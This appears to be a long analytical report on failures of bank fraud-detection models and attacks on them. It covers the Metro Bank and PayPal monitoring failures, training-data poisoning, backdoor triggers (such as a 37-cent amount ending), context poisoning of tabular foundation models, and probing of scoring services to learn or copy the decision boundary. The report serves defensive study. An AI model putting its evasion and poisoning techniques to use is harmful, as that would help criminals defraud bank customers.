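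Between June 2016 and December 2020, the bank failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions, about 6% of the total. They were worth over £51 billion. The date error accounted for at least 46.7 million of them, and the bank could not fully separate the rest from other data problems. The gap systematically affected accounts that customers used immediately. In *Metro Bank*, the law firm Hickman & Rose argues that criminals are at least as likely as other customers to use an account immediately. The firm offers no data, but the argument is plausible for accounts that criminals open to move money quickly.

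The monitoring system kept the rejected records in folders, but nobody regularly reviewed them. The folders also held internal transfers that needed no monitoring, which hid the true size of the gap. Less senior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018. In January 2018, a committee that included senior managers agreed to a review, then removed the decision from its minutes because nobody had yet substantiated the concern. An internal report that spring warned that the bank did not compare records in its source systems with those in the monitoring system, so a missing record might "fail silently".

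Metro Bank finally found the date error on 17 April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its core banking system. After it applied a fix in July, rejected transaction records fell from about 1.35 million that month to 438 in August.

Repairing the feed did not recover the missing alerts, because the system could not load a transaction once its date had passed. The bank had to recreate the monitoring rules in a separate exercise, and a coding error in that exercise left out more than 1,400 customers. The work ended in March 2022, almost six years after the system went live. It generated 15,108 alerts and led to 153 new reports of suspicious activity and 43 account-closure notices. Despite the gap, the bank had already filed 1,403 reports about customers in the review.

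### PayPal's direct debits in August 2025

A failure at PayPal in August 2025 spread to other firms within days. PayPal can collect a customer's payment by direct debit, which means instructing the customer's bank to pay. The German Savings Banks Association confirmed that PayPal had initiated unauthorised direct debits against various banks, according to the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. The association said the incident significantly affected payments across Europe, particularly in Germany. Customers of its member banks noticed the disruption for several hours on Monday, 25 August, according to it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe*.

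PayPal (2025) told investors that a coding error in a system update had caused the disruption, which briefly affected processing for less than 5% of the company's customers in Germany.

The newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that PayPal's fraud filter had failed completely or largely at the end of the previous week, so that PayPal sent debits to banks without proper checks. It also reported that German banks blocked payments worth more than €10 billion, but it named no sources for the figure. The Paypers' *German banks halt EUR 10 billion in PayPal transactions over fraud* (2025) reports that an anonymous banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. The €10 billion is therefore an unconfirmed estimate of blocked payments, many of them legitimate, not of money stolen.

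No public account shows whether a machine-learning model failed. If the newspaper was right about the filter, the software may have crashed and let payments through, given every payment the same safe score, or never received the debits. In each case, the banks would have received the same unfiltered debits.

After PayPal's filter reportedly failed open, the banks in effect failed closed by stopping legitimate debits along with suspicious ones, so merchants received money late for genuine sales. The clean-up took longer than the technical repair. Helaba, which processes payments for the savings banks, had individual payments checked by hand to avoid booking any twice, according to heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. The retailer Otto reportedly suspended PayPal payments. Luxembourg's financial regulator, which supervises PayPal in Europe, saw no disruption serious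 enough to require its intervention.

PayPal reported that the disruption had little effect on the total value of payments but raised its expenses, mostly because it set aside more money for transaction losses. In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said the added expenses had reduced growth in transaction margin (the revenue left after the direct costs of payments) by 1.5 percentage points.

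Blocked debits could also distort later training. A payment firm may use debits that banks return unpaid as evidence of fraud. After a mass block, many returns result from the banks' emergency response, so the firm would have to exclude them from its training data or risk its next model scoring honest customers as fraudsters.

### How people noticed

The three companies discovered their failures in very different ways.

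| Case | How the failure came to light | Time before anyone found it | Time from discovery to main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | An automated test detected errors | 3 minutes | About 3 hours |
| PayPal | Banks noticed suspicious debits | Probably a few days | A few days at most |
| Metro Bank | Staff tested an upgrade to another system | Almost 3 years | About 3 months |

Cloudflare's failure was easy to detect because ordinary visitors saw error pages. PayPal's apparently produced no such signal at first, but the banks had their own checks and a reason to object to the debits. At Metro Bank, a transaction that monitoring missed caused the customer no immediate trouble, and a money launderer would have had little reason to report it. Failures that help criminals without inconveniencing anyone else can last the longest, and some may never become public because nobody finds them.

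If a bank's fraud-scoring service stops returning scores or causes many payments to be refused, errors or complaints will quickly follow. Scores stuck at the safe end may first show up as an empty investigation queue, and broken features as a gradual rise in reported fraud. Monitoring the spread of scores could reveal either problem sooner. Payments that bypass the model have no scores, so the bank has to count payments before and after the service to detect them.

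Metro Bank began a daily check for missing records on 17 December 2020. Each day, its data store sends the monitoring system a count of the records it has supplied. The bank compares this count with the total number of records the system accepted or rejected, and staff receive an email if the two differ. The check finds records lost on the way, but it doesn't flag rejected records, because they are included in the total. The date error caused millions of such rejections, so staff also need to watch the number of rejected records and find out why it rises.

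## How fraud models are poisoned through their training data

Wrong labels or features can enter a bank's training data by accident, through a fault, or on purpose, in a poisoning attack. The attacker wants the next model to make mistakes that benefit them. An outsider can attempt this without breaking into the bank, because the training data come from payments, including those that criminals make.

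### How a missed fraud changes the model

The main way to poison a fraud model starts with a successful fraud. A criminal who controls a customer's account makes a payment that scores below the alert threshold. If the customer does not complain, the bank records the payment as legitimate and includes it when it next trains the model. Enough of these mislabelled payments can cause the retrained model to pass fraud it would otherwise have flagged.

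Suppose a model flags a customer's first transfer to a new recipient if it exceeds €1,000. A criminal makes several transfers of €900, and nobody reports them. After retraining, the limit might rise to €1,100, so the criminal can take €1,050 next time. Real models combine many features instead of using a single limit, but the process is the same.

A missed fraud also changes the customer's payment history, which can affect later scores without any retraining. The missed €900 transfer raises the customer's recent average, so a later transfer of €1,000 looks less unusual.

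Every bank mislabels some fraud even when it isn't under attack. The example bank at first labels the 300 frauds it misses each day as legitimate. An attacker adds far fewer wrong labels but can concentrate them on one method of fraud.

### A simulated attack on bank transfers

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated training-data poisoning with two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, about 584,000 from 2012 and 2013 and about 471,000 from 2014 and 2015. The data contained very few real frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones until about 1% of transfers were fraudulent.

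The simulated attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers and can watch their transfers and make new ones in their names. The attacker first trains a substitute for the bank's model. A program then proposes transfers whose amounts and times fit each victim's habits. If the substitute flags a proposal, the program lowers the amount and tries again. When the attacker knew little about the bank's model, the substitute rejected about nine in ten proposals.

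The attacker submits the remaining transfers to the bank. If the bank's model flags a transfer, the bank blocks the account and the attack on that victim ends. Otherwise, the transfer enters the training data as legitimate, and the attacker returns later with larger amounts. The bank retrains its model every week or every two weeks. Each simulation lasted two months, and the researchers averaged the results of three simulations.

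The researchers modeled attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed knew nothing about the bank's model and had only some of the victims' past transfers and a separate set of bank data. The second also knew which features the model used and how often the bank retrained it. The third had an exact copy of the model, which the researchers consider hardly achievable in practice.

With limited knowledge (the lower two levels), the attacker stole an average total of €41,995 to €388,342 from the 30 victims, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim, depending on the bank's model and the attacker's strategy. The researchers report that the bank detected 55% to 91% of these attacks, although their detailed results go as low as 53%. These percentages are the share of victims for whom the bank flagged at least one fraud, often after earlier ones had succeeded. Knowing the features and the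 schedule did not consistently help the attacker. With an exact copy of the model, the attacker was never detected and stole up to €1,029,231.

Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most tests. The exception was a neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, where weekly retraining almost doubled the thefts.

The choice of model mattered much more. The researchers tested six kinds, including boosted trees (XGBoost) and a random forest, which averages many separately trained decision trees. The table shows average thefts by an attacker with no knowledge of the model, with and without the researchers' own defence. The second column shows the share of legitimate transfers that each model wrongly flagged in ordinary tests without the defence.

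| Bank's model | Legitimate transfers flagged | Average theft, no defence | Average theft, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | 9.4% | €53,000 | €49,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €4,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €1,000 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 4.9% | €256,000 | €63,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €114,000 |
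| Support vector machine (a straight boundary between classes) | 4.4% | €291,000 | €25,000 |

Without the defence, the attacker stole less when the model flagged more legitimate transfers. The two random-forest systems may therefore have resisted the attack partly because they flagged more transfers overall. Six models are too few to prove this, but the pattern makes the study only weak evidence that random forests are inherently safer.

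The study also doesn't show how much of the damage came from poisoning, because every simulated bank retrained its model and there was no unchanged model for comparison. The attacker's weekly takings rose by about 21% to 128% on average in the limited-knowledge tests, but the attacker was deliberately increasing the amounts. The attacker added only about 55 to 114 frauds to almost 476,000 transfers, which may have been too few to change the model much. Lunghi and colleagues' objection that an outsider would have to inject a great many payments therefore still applies. The simulation provides better evidence that criminals can evade detection by imitating customers than that retraining helps them do it.

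Two other assumptions favour the attacker. The simulated victims never report the missing money, though many real customers would notice losses of this size within two months. The attacker's substitute model was trained on the same bank's older transfers, and the researchers acknowledge they did not test the effect of using different data.

### A defence and its cost in false alerts

Paladini and colleagues' defence trains the model on imitation frauds before any criminal attempts them. The bank trains a model as usual, then picks real transfers at random and changes details such as the recipient's account, the internet address and the session. It keeps the amount and time, because a careful criminal would match those to the customer's habits. If the model passes an altered transfer as legitimate, the bank adds it to the training data labelled as fraud and trains the model again. The bank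 repeats this each time it retrains.

The defence worked very well for XGBoost, with nothing stolen in four of the six combinations of attacker strategy and limited knowledge. It did little for the random forest combined with an anomaly detector, and in one setting thefts from that system rose by 32%. Against an attacker with full knowledge, it reduced thefts by 18% to 84%, but the attacker still avoided detection. The defence was also better at stopping a victim's first fraud than later ones.

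The researchers compared it with two existing methods, neither of which gave a consistent benefit. One removes unusual examples from the training data, but it failed because the attacker's transfers were designed to look ordinary. The other trains a neural network on small mathematical distortions of its inputs.

The new defence increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. If the example bank's 2,300 false alerts rose by the same percentages and its 700 correct alerts stayed the same, its daily workload would be as follows.

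| | False alerts | All alerts | Compared with capacity of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,300 | 3,000 | 600 below |
| 13.37% more false alerts | 2,608 | 3,308 | 292 below |
| 82.72% more false alerts | 4,203 | 4,903 | 1,303 above |

At the lower end, the defence would use about half the team's spare capacity. At the upper end, the queue would grow by about 1,300 cases a day, and the bank would need 17 more investigators to keep up. A rise of 26% would use up all the spare capacity. The bank could raise its threshold to reduce alerts, but it would then miss some frauds it now catches.

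These figures show the scale of the problem but do not predict what a particular bank would face. The models in the study wrongly flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of legitimate transfers, compared with 0.23% at the example bank. At the study's rates, the example bank would get more than 43,000 false alerts a day before adding any defence. A model that raised few enough alerts for a real team to investigate might be affected differently by the extra training examples, and might also miss more of the attacker's transfers in the first place.

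### Insiders, false disputes and flipped labels

The attacker that Paladini and colleagues describe cannot choose labels, because the bank assigns them, but an insider may be able to. At the example bank, an investigator closes 80 cases a day, of which about 19 are real frauds. A corrupt investigator who marked all of those frauds as legitimate would mislabel almost 3% of the frauds the bank flags. Customer complaints would expose some of the changes. Someone with access to the stored labels could change many more, and could choose those that protect one merchant or group of accounts.

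A false dispute produces the opposite error. A customer makes a purchase, then tells the bank that someone else made it, usually to get the money back. If the bank accepts the claim, an ordinary purchase enters the training data as fraud. If the example bank accepted 100 false disputes a day, and every real fraud eventually received the correct label, about 9% of its fraud labels would be wrong. The next model might raise more false alarms on similar purchases, even if none of the customers meant to affect it.

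Researchers often study wrong labels by changing some at random, which they call label flipping. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest to detect fraud in 1,000,000 insurance claims, then trained another after flipping 5% of the labels. Recall fell from 88% to 47%, and precision from 79% to 38%. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, by Zeng and colleagues, cites the fall in recall as evidence that random label changes can cause severe errors in finance.

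The paper reports in one place that the researchers flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of fraud labels. The difference is large when fraud is rare. At the example bank, flipping 5% of fraud labels would create 50 errors a day. Flipping 5% of all labels would create 50,000, and about 98% of the payments labelled "fraud" would then be legitimate.

The results are also inconsistent with one another. Kure and colleagues report that the poisoned model wrongly flagged 2.8% of legitimate claims and had an accuracy of 74.5%. With that false-positive rate and the reported recall and precision, accuracy would have to be about 95%. They claim in the abstract that defences restored accuracy by 15% to 20% on average, but the results section contains no test of a defence. They also do not identify the source of the insurance records. Wrong labels can certainly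 harm a fraud model, but the fall from 88% to 47% is not a reliable estimate of the harm.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's preferred answer when an input contains a particular mark, called a trigger. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and gives them the desired label. The model can still work normally on inputs without the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) contrasts this with label flipping, which researchers generally use to study a broad loss of quality. A bank would therefore be more likely to notice widespread label flipping than a backdoor.

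In a hypothetical attack on a payments model, the trigger might be an amount ending in an unusual number of cents, provided the model uses a feature that captures it. A criminal could make suspicious-looking transfers of amounts ending in 37 cents between accounts they control. Nobody would lose money or complain, so the bank would correctly label the transfers legitimate. If enough of them got past the current model, the next model might learn to treat that ending as a sign of safety, and the criminal could then use it in a real fraud.

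Clean-label attacks poison training data while leaving the labels correct. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data using verified examples, points out that these attacks survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. Boosted trees can also be vulnerable to backdoors. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which Pleiter and colleagues implanted strong backdoors in XGBoost and in neural networks built for tables.

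A bank that trains a model jointly with others may also be exposed to poisoning at another institution. In federated learning, each bank trains on its own customers' data and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a central server, which combines them. This protects customers' privacy, but the server cannot inspect the data behind each change. Zeng and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could put a backdoor into the shared model this way.

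### Models that take examples at prediction time

Some newer models can be poisoned without retraining. A tabular foundation model learns general patterns from a large collection of tables before a bank uses it. To classify a new payment, it takes the payment's details and a set of labelled examples, called the context. If the bank refreshed the context every day, a wrong label could affect scores the next day.

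Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two public network-intrusion datasets. The models had to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, so the results do not measure fraud detection. Each test used 2,000 labelled examples as context and 1,000 other records to measure performance, and the researchers repeated it five times.

Backdoors worked when the researchers added a trigger to only ten of the 2,000 examples and labelled those ten harmless. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 then classified 96% of attacks containing the trigger as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% of them as harmless. On the other dataset, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. Even with 20% of the context poisoned on the first dataset, both models still classified more than 99.8% of ordinary records correctly, so checking overall accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

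Wrong labels without a trigger did less damage. With 5% of labels corrupted on the first dataset, both models remained at least 99% accurate. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate, but TabICL fell to 88.2%. The researchers also tried choosing genuine, correctly labelled examples close to the boundary between the two classes. Accuracy did not consistently fall, even when such examples made up 20% of the context, though other ways of choosing examples might do more damage.

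The main trigger deliberately set certain features to an extreme value of 10, on a scale where most values lie within a few units of zero, so a simple check on input ranges might catch it. The researchers trained XGBoost on clean data, and the backdoor and label-flipping tests did not affect it. This comparison confirms that the attack worked through the context, but it is not evidence that XGBoost resists poisoning.

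A small context may be easier to poison than a large training set. Ten payments would be 0.5% of a 2,000-example context but only 0.001% of the example bank's payments in one day. The damage should also be easier to undo, because the attack does not change the model. If the bank identified the bad examples, it could remove them and score the next payment without retraining.

### What controls on training data can catch

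Label provenance is a record of where each label came from, such as an investigator's verdict, a customer's complaint or the absence of any complaint. It lets a bank find every label that a suspect employee assigned, or remove a batch of disputes that turned out to be false. Kure and colleagues describe a method by Baracaldo and colleagues (2017) that uses the origin of training data to filter out poisoned examples. It detected poisoning better than earlier methods but needs thorough records, and its developers did not test how well it scales to large datasets.

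Provenance is much less useful against missed fraud, because an attacker's payment that nobody reported would have the same recorded origin as the legitimate payments around it.

Delayed inclusion means waiting before using a payment for training, so that customers have time to report fraud. Most of the card blocks that Nguyen and colleagues studied came within ten days of the first fraud, so a two-week wait would correct many labels before training. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, a two-month wait, which they did not test, would have kept all the attacker's transfers out of the training data until the attack ended. The transfers would still have entered the victims' payment histories.

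Waiting also makes the model slower to learn about new kinds of fraud. A bank can limit this lag by adding confirmed frauds to the training data immediately and waiting only to add payments that it presumes legitimate. Waiting will not correct the label of a fraud that nobody notices, or expose a clean-label attack between accounts that the criminal owns.

A trusted test set contains payments whose labels people have checked and which the bank keeps out of training. If recall on this set fell from 88% to 47%, the bank would have clear grounds to reject the new model. But a backdoor would remain hidden unless the test set contained its trigger. Slow poisoning that affects a few customers is also hard to detect this way. Paladini and colleagues note that a noticeable fall in performance might appear only after a long time and many fraudulent transfers. The set also needs regular updates as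 fraud changes, and each update could introduce wrong labels.

Comparing a new model with the previous one can reveal changes that an overall score hides. The bank runs both on the same recent payments and examines the disagreements. This could expose a group of accounts that the new model scores as safer than the previous one did. However, models should change when fraud changes, so many disagreements will be harmless. If the two models disagreed on 0.5% of the example bank's payments, the bank would have 5,000 cases a day to explain, more than its investigators could review even if they did nothing else.

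Gradual poisoning can also make each new model look almost the same as the last. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2024), who added a few malicious examples in each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten, and 30% after fifteen. The data were artificial and had only two features, so the timing may differ for a bank's model. Comparing each model with both its predecessor and an older, trusted version would make a slow change easier to see.

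Little direct evidence exists on how well these controls would work together at a bank. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real financial conditions. Provenance checks and delays can keep some bad labels from reaching the model, while test sets and comparisons can help detect damage afterwards. A patient outsider whose frauds nobody reports could get past all four controls.

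### Whether criminals have done this

Neither Paladini and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues document a confirmed case of criminals poisoning a bank's fraud model. The first study is a simulation, and the second's examples of data poisoning are experiments. The lack of confirmed cases in these studies is weak evidence that such attacks never happen, because a bank that discovered one would have little reason to publicise it, and a deliberately poisoned label can look exactly like an ordinary missed fraud. To prove poisoning, the bank would have to show that someone intended to influence the model, or at least that the fraudulent payments changed how it scored later ones.

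## How fraudsters probe a scoring service and what limits them

Unlike poisoning, probing does not change the model or its training data. How much a fraudster can learn depends on what each response reveals and how many payments they can attempt.

### What the responses reveal

A fraudster whose payment is approved learns that the card works and that the payment probably scored below the threshold. A refusal is harder to interpret unless the response gives the reason, because the bank may have refused for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as an empty account or a wrong security code.

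A request for extra authentication can reveal that the score fell in a middle band, too high to approve the payment but too low to refuse it. This clue is weaker in Europe, where many payments need extra authentication anyway. A delay can also be a clue, because a transfer that usually takes seconds but stays pending for twenty minutes has probably gone to an investigator.

Fraudsters can learn more per attempt from a score than from a plain approval or refusal. An approval or refusal carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 99 carries up to 6.6 bits, so 600 scores could in principle reveal as much information as nearly 4,000 approvals and refusals. Lunghi and colleagues' 2023 review lists some attack methods that need the model's numerical output and others that need only its decisions. Cardholders do not see the score, but a criminal who got into a merchant's or bank's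 systems might.

### Card testing

In card testing, fraudsters attempt online purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. Card networks also use a broader term, enumeration, which Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines as automated testing through online purchases to guess a card's full number, security code or expiry date. These attempts teach the fraudster about the cards rather than the fraud model. If a purchase is declined because of the model's score, the tester can mistakenly discard a card that works.

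The current figures come from Visa, which sells tools against card testing. Visa (2026) reports that enumeration worldwide rose 35% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, while fraud losses on the affected cards fell 21.4%. If both figures cover the same activity, the loss per attempt fell by about 42%. Visa partly credits its operations centre, which blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous six months. That count could have risen because criminals made more attempts or because Visa caught a larger share, so the fall in losses is better evidence of progress. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) reports a smaller fall of 16% in losses from enumeration in the second half of 2025.

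The trend differs by region. Visa (2026) reports that Canada's rate of enumeration fraud fell 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026, but the money lost rose 11.7%. Europe was the only other region where losses rose as the rate fell.

Card testing often comes before a larger theft. The Paypers' *Visa announces generative AI-powered fraud solution* reports earlier Visa figures that put yearly losses at $1.1 billion. In those figures, 33% of enumerated accounts had fraud within five days of a criminal obtaining the details. A bank that notices the tests can replace the cards before they are used for fraud, and Visa (2025) describes a service that alerts issuers to such accounts.

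### Learning the boundary and copying the model

Other fraudsters want to find the model's decision boundary, the line between payments it passes and payments it flags. If a bank refused every payment above a secret limit between €0 and €1,000, a fraudster could find the limit to within €1 in ten attempts by halving the range each time. A model with hundreds of features has no single limit, because the amount it will pass depends on the payment's other features.

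A fraudster can copy the model by training a substitute that makes similar decisions, then try out frauds on it without risking a card, as the attacker did in Paladini and colleagues' simulation of poisoning. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. To train the copy, the fraudster needs either many responses from the bank or a set of past payments with fraud labels. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) consider copying from labelled payments extremely hard in practice, because criminals can rarely obtain them. A copy also goes out of date when the bank retrains its model.

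### Why payments are harder to probe than images

Many methods for fooling classifiers come from research on image recognition, where an attacker can send the classifier thousands of slightly different versions of a picture and knows every pixel in each one. A fraudster, however, can practise only by attempting real payments. Each attempt uses one of a limited number of cards, and a refusal may lead the bank to block the card.

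Fraudsters also see only part of the model's input. They choose the amount and the merchant, but the model combines these with features from the card's history and often the merchant's. The same €80 purchase may pass on one card and fail on another, so responses from different cards are hard to compare. To see a card's history, a fraudster might need to install malware on the customer's device, which is much harder than obtaining a stolen card number. Earlier research cited in *FRAUD-RLA* suggests that most fraudsters do not adapt their first payment to the cardholder's habits.

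Fraudsters get some feedback late because a bank often takes days to block a compromised card, so they may repeat an approach that seemed to work and lose the cards later.

Fraudsters have one advantage over people who attack image classifiers. Researchers usually require altered images to look normal to a human, but investigators review very few payments, so an odd-looking payment can still succeed if the model passes it.

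### A program that learns from refusals

*FRAUD-RLA*, published in February 2025, tests how well an attacker could do under these restrictions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In each round, the program receives a new simulated payment with some features already fixed and chooses the values of the others. It earns a reward of 1 if the fraud system approves the payment and 0 if the system refuses it, then adjusts its next choices. The program has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that already work, because the fraud fails whenever a test payment is refused.

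Lunghi and colleagues tested a fraud system that combined a machine-learning model, either a random forest or a neural network, with a rule that refused payments with extreme values. They used simulated card payments, real European card payments from 2013 and artificial data. The table shows, at each point, the share of attempts so far that had succeeded.

| Model and data | Features outside the attacker's control | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
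|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated payments | None | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, simulated payments | Customer and merchant history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, simulated payments | None | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, simulated payments | Customer and merchant history | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest, real payments | Three-quarters of features | 46% | 57% | 64% |
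| Neural network, real payments | Three-quarters of features | 88% | 94% | 96% |

In the rows on history, the attacker could neither see nor change the history features. In the last two rows, the attacker could see a third of the features it could not control.

These averages include the early failures, so they understate how much the program had learned by the end. In the first row, about 88% of attempts 1,001 to 4,000 succeeded. When the history was hidden, only 29% did, so the program learned very little about the random forest from 3,000 more attempts.

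Hiding the history did not protect the neural network, although both models caught just over 80% of frauds in an ordinary test on the simulated payments. A model's recall on past fraud is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will detect fraud by someone who adapts to it.

The researchers compared their program with mimicry, in which an attacker imitates genuine payments and learns nothing from refusals. Mimicry got past the random forest up to 86% of the time when the attacker controlled every feature, but only 26% when the attacker could not control the history. It worked about as well with a sample of 1,000 genuine payments as with the full training set. A small leak of ordinary customer data could therefore replace a lot of probing, but only against a model that depends little on history.

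The experiment makes some things too easy for the attacker. Feedback is immediate and final, nothing limits the rate of attempts, and there are no features with fixed categories, such as merchant type. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and do not consider the program an immediate threat to any real system.

The test may also use a stricter fraud model than a bank would. The researchers balanced the data so that half of the payments were fraudulent. On the simulated payments, the random forest's recall of 82% and precision of 95% imply that it wrongly flagged about 4% of legitimate payments, compared with 0.23% at the example bank. A model with the bank's lower rate would probably let more of the attacker's attempts through.

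### How far 600 attempts would go

A bank can estimate how much a fraudster could learn before running out of cards. Suppose a fraudster has 200 stolen cards and the bank allows three attempts on each:

200 cards × 3 attempts = 600 observations

At three attempts per card, the 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts in *FRAUD-RLA* would need 100, 334 and 1,334 cards. A limit of 600 attempts would not stop an attack on the neural network, which let through most payments in the first 300 attempts. The limit would also add little protection for the random forest with hidden history, where even 4,000 attempts brought almost no improvement. It would help most with the random forest whose features the attacker fully controlled, because it would end the attack while most payments were still failing.

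Blocking a card at its first refusal reduces the budget further. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts per card is:

attempts per card = 1 + p + p²

If the bank blocks each card after its first refused payment, an attacker who succeeds on a quarter of attempts can make about 1.3 attempts per card, or 260 in total. At an 80% success rate, the attacker can make about 2.4 per card, or 490 in total. Blocking cards therefore prevents the most attempts when the model is already working well. But if the example bank refused every payment that raised an alert and blocked the card, up to 2,300 honest customers a day would lose the use of their cards.

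The number of attempts criminals can make also depends on how many cards they can get. With 2,000 cards, the same limit would allow 6,000 attempts, more than the longest test in *FRAUD-RLA*. Visa reports that the number of stolen card details it recovered from data breaches rose by more than 1,200% in the first half of 2026, so a bank cannot assume cards will stay scarce. Visa also reports that criminals use AI to test payment controls, which could make each attempt cheaper but would not give them more cards.

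### Which changes an attacker can make

*FraudBench*, released in August 2026, shows how much an attack's result depends on which changes to a record the researchers allow. Its main attack uses full knowledge of a neural network to alter each record slightly, in ten steps, and change the model's prediction. Some altered records are impossible, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and a bank could reject them before scoring. Because the attack needs no trial payments, it cannot show how many attempts a fraudster would need.

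The largest contrast comes from data on loan defaults, not payments. When Zeng and colleagues let the program change anything and discarded the impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful changes per run remained. They then had the program recalculate the monthly instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term after each step, and change only fields that a borrower could influence. The number of feasible successes rose to 2,832.3, with the same model and the same limit on the size of each change. The first attack had few successes because it wasted effort on impossible records, so its result was not evidence that the model was safe.

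With only the instalment corrected, 2,071 of the changed predictions (73%) were feasible. When the program was limited to the borrower's own fields, the number of changed predictions stayed almost the same and all of them were feasible. Borrowers evidently control enough of the model's inputs to change its predictions.

Limiting the attacker had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments that includes card details. The program averaged 93.7 feasible successes when it had to use valid categories but could change any field, and 4.3 when it could change only fields that an attacker might plausibly control. Zeng and colleagues conclude that much of the useful evidence in this dataset lies in fields that the attacker cannot change. This is consistent with the random forest's resistance in *FRAUD-RLA* and suggests that banks should prefer such fields where they can.

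All these counts include any changed prediction, so some of the successes may be legitimate records that the program made look fraudulent, which would not help a fraudster. The permitted changes also carry no penalty, whereas a real fraudster who had to halve the amount of each theft might give up.

The researchers also found that input clipping was not a reliable defence. Clipping replaces extreme values with a preset limit, here three standard deviations from the average. The researchers measured performance with a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. Under attack, clipping lowered the score from 0.412 to 0.367 on the online payments and from 0.501 to 0.326 on simulated card payments, and made no difference on the loans. The attack moved numerical values by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so most altered values stayed well inside the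 limits. Clipping may also have removed extreme values that helped the model to recognise fraud.

Training the neural network on altered records worked better. The network then scored 0.453 on the online payments, 0.577 on the simulated payments and 0.316 on the loans, where the undefended model scored 0.105. The researchers tested it with the same kind of attack they had used in training, so a fraudster with a different method might do better.

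### Effects on alerts, customers and labels

Even unsuccessful probing can disrupt a bank. If each attempt raised its own alert, 6,000 attempts in one day would leave the example bank with a backlog that took nine days to clear.

The cards belong to real customers, who may find them blocked while travelling or paying a bill. Visa lists calls to customer service and replacement cards among the costs of enumeration. If the model uses a merchant's recent refusals as a feature, an attack through one merchant also makes everyone else who buys there look riskier.

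Probing can also distort the bank's labels and performance figures. Suppose criminals send 10,000 crude test payments in a day, and the example bank automatically refuses them all and labels them as fraud. The service has then flagged 10,700 of 11,000 frauds, so its measured recall rises from 70% to 97% and its precision from 23% to 82%, but it still misses the same 300 ordinary frauds. A model trained on that day's data would learn mostly about card testing. The bank can avoid these problems by counting each burst of test payments separately and using only a sample of it for training. Test payments that succeed and go unreported are wrongly labelled as legitimate, which may poison the next model.

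### Countermeasures

Limits on the number of attempts, which payment firms call velocity controls, work best together. A limit of three per card does not stop a fraudster from moving to the next card. If the bank or merchant also allowed only five attempts per device, 600 attempts would require 120 devices, or a convincing way to fake them. A limit per merchant catches attacks concentrated on a small shop, but 600 attempts spread over a day are only 25 an hour, which would hardly stand out at a large shop. A strict limit there would turn away genuine shoppers during a sale.

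Vague refusal messages make card testing harder. If a wrong security code, a closed account and a high fraud score all produce the same message, the tester cannot tell which detail to correct. Neither can an honest customer who has mistyped the code, so the bank may need to explain the refusal in its app after the customer logs in. However, the bank cannot hide whether a payment went through. The program in *FRAUD-RLA* learned from approvals and refusals alone, so vague messages would not have stopped it.

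A bank can make its decisions less predictable by refusing or holding some payments at random. The fraudster would have to repeat attempts to tell random refusals from those based on the score. But refusing even 0.1% of the example bank's payments at random would affect about 1,000 customers a day. Random checks after approval do not inconvenience customers in the same way, but they rarely find a particular attack. If the bank used all 600 spare reviews on randomly chosen payments, it would have only about a 30% chance of picking even one of the fraudster's 600 attempts. Choosing at random from payments that scored just below the threshold should improve the odds of catching someone probing it. Neither *FRAUD-RLA* nor *FraudBench* tested random decisions or reviews, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

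Fraudsters get around the other limits mainly by spreading out their attempts, and detecting linked attempts counters this. If the 200 cards came from 50 banks, each bank would see an average of four cards and 12 attempts, too few to stand out. A card network or large processor could see all 600 attempts and connect them through a shared device, merchant or pattern of timing. Visa (2026) says its own monitoring can identify coordinated activity that looks isolated to any one institution. Visa has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the arithmetic above supports it.

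Links between attempts can be wrong. Customers in the same office or university may share an internet address, so a bank that blocked every card connected to a suspicious address would also block innocent customers. It is safer to base a block on several independent links than on one. Once the bank is confident that attempts belong together, it can give investigators one case instead of hundreds, replace the affected cards, and review any payments the model approved before using them as training data.

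## Controlling who may call or change the service

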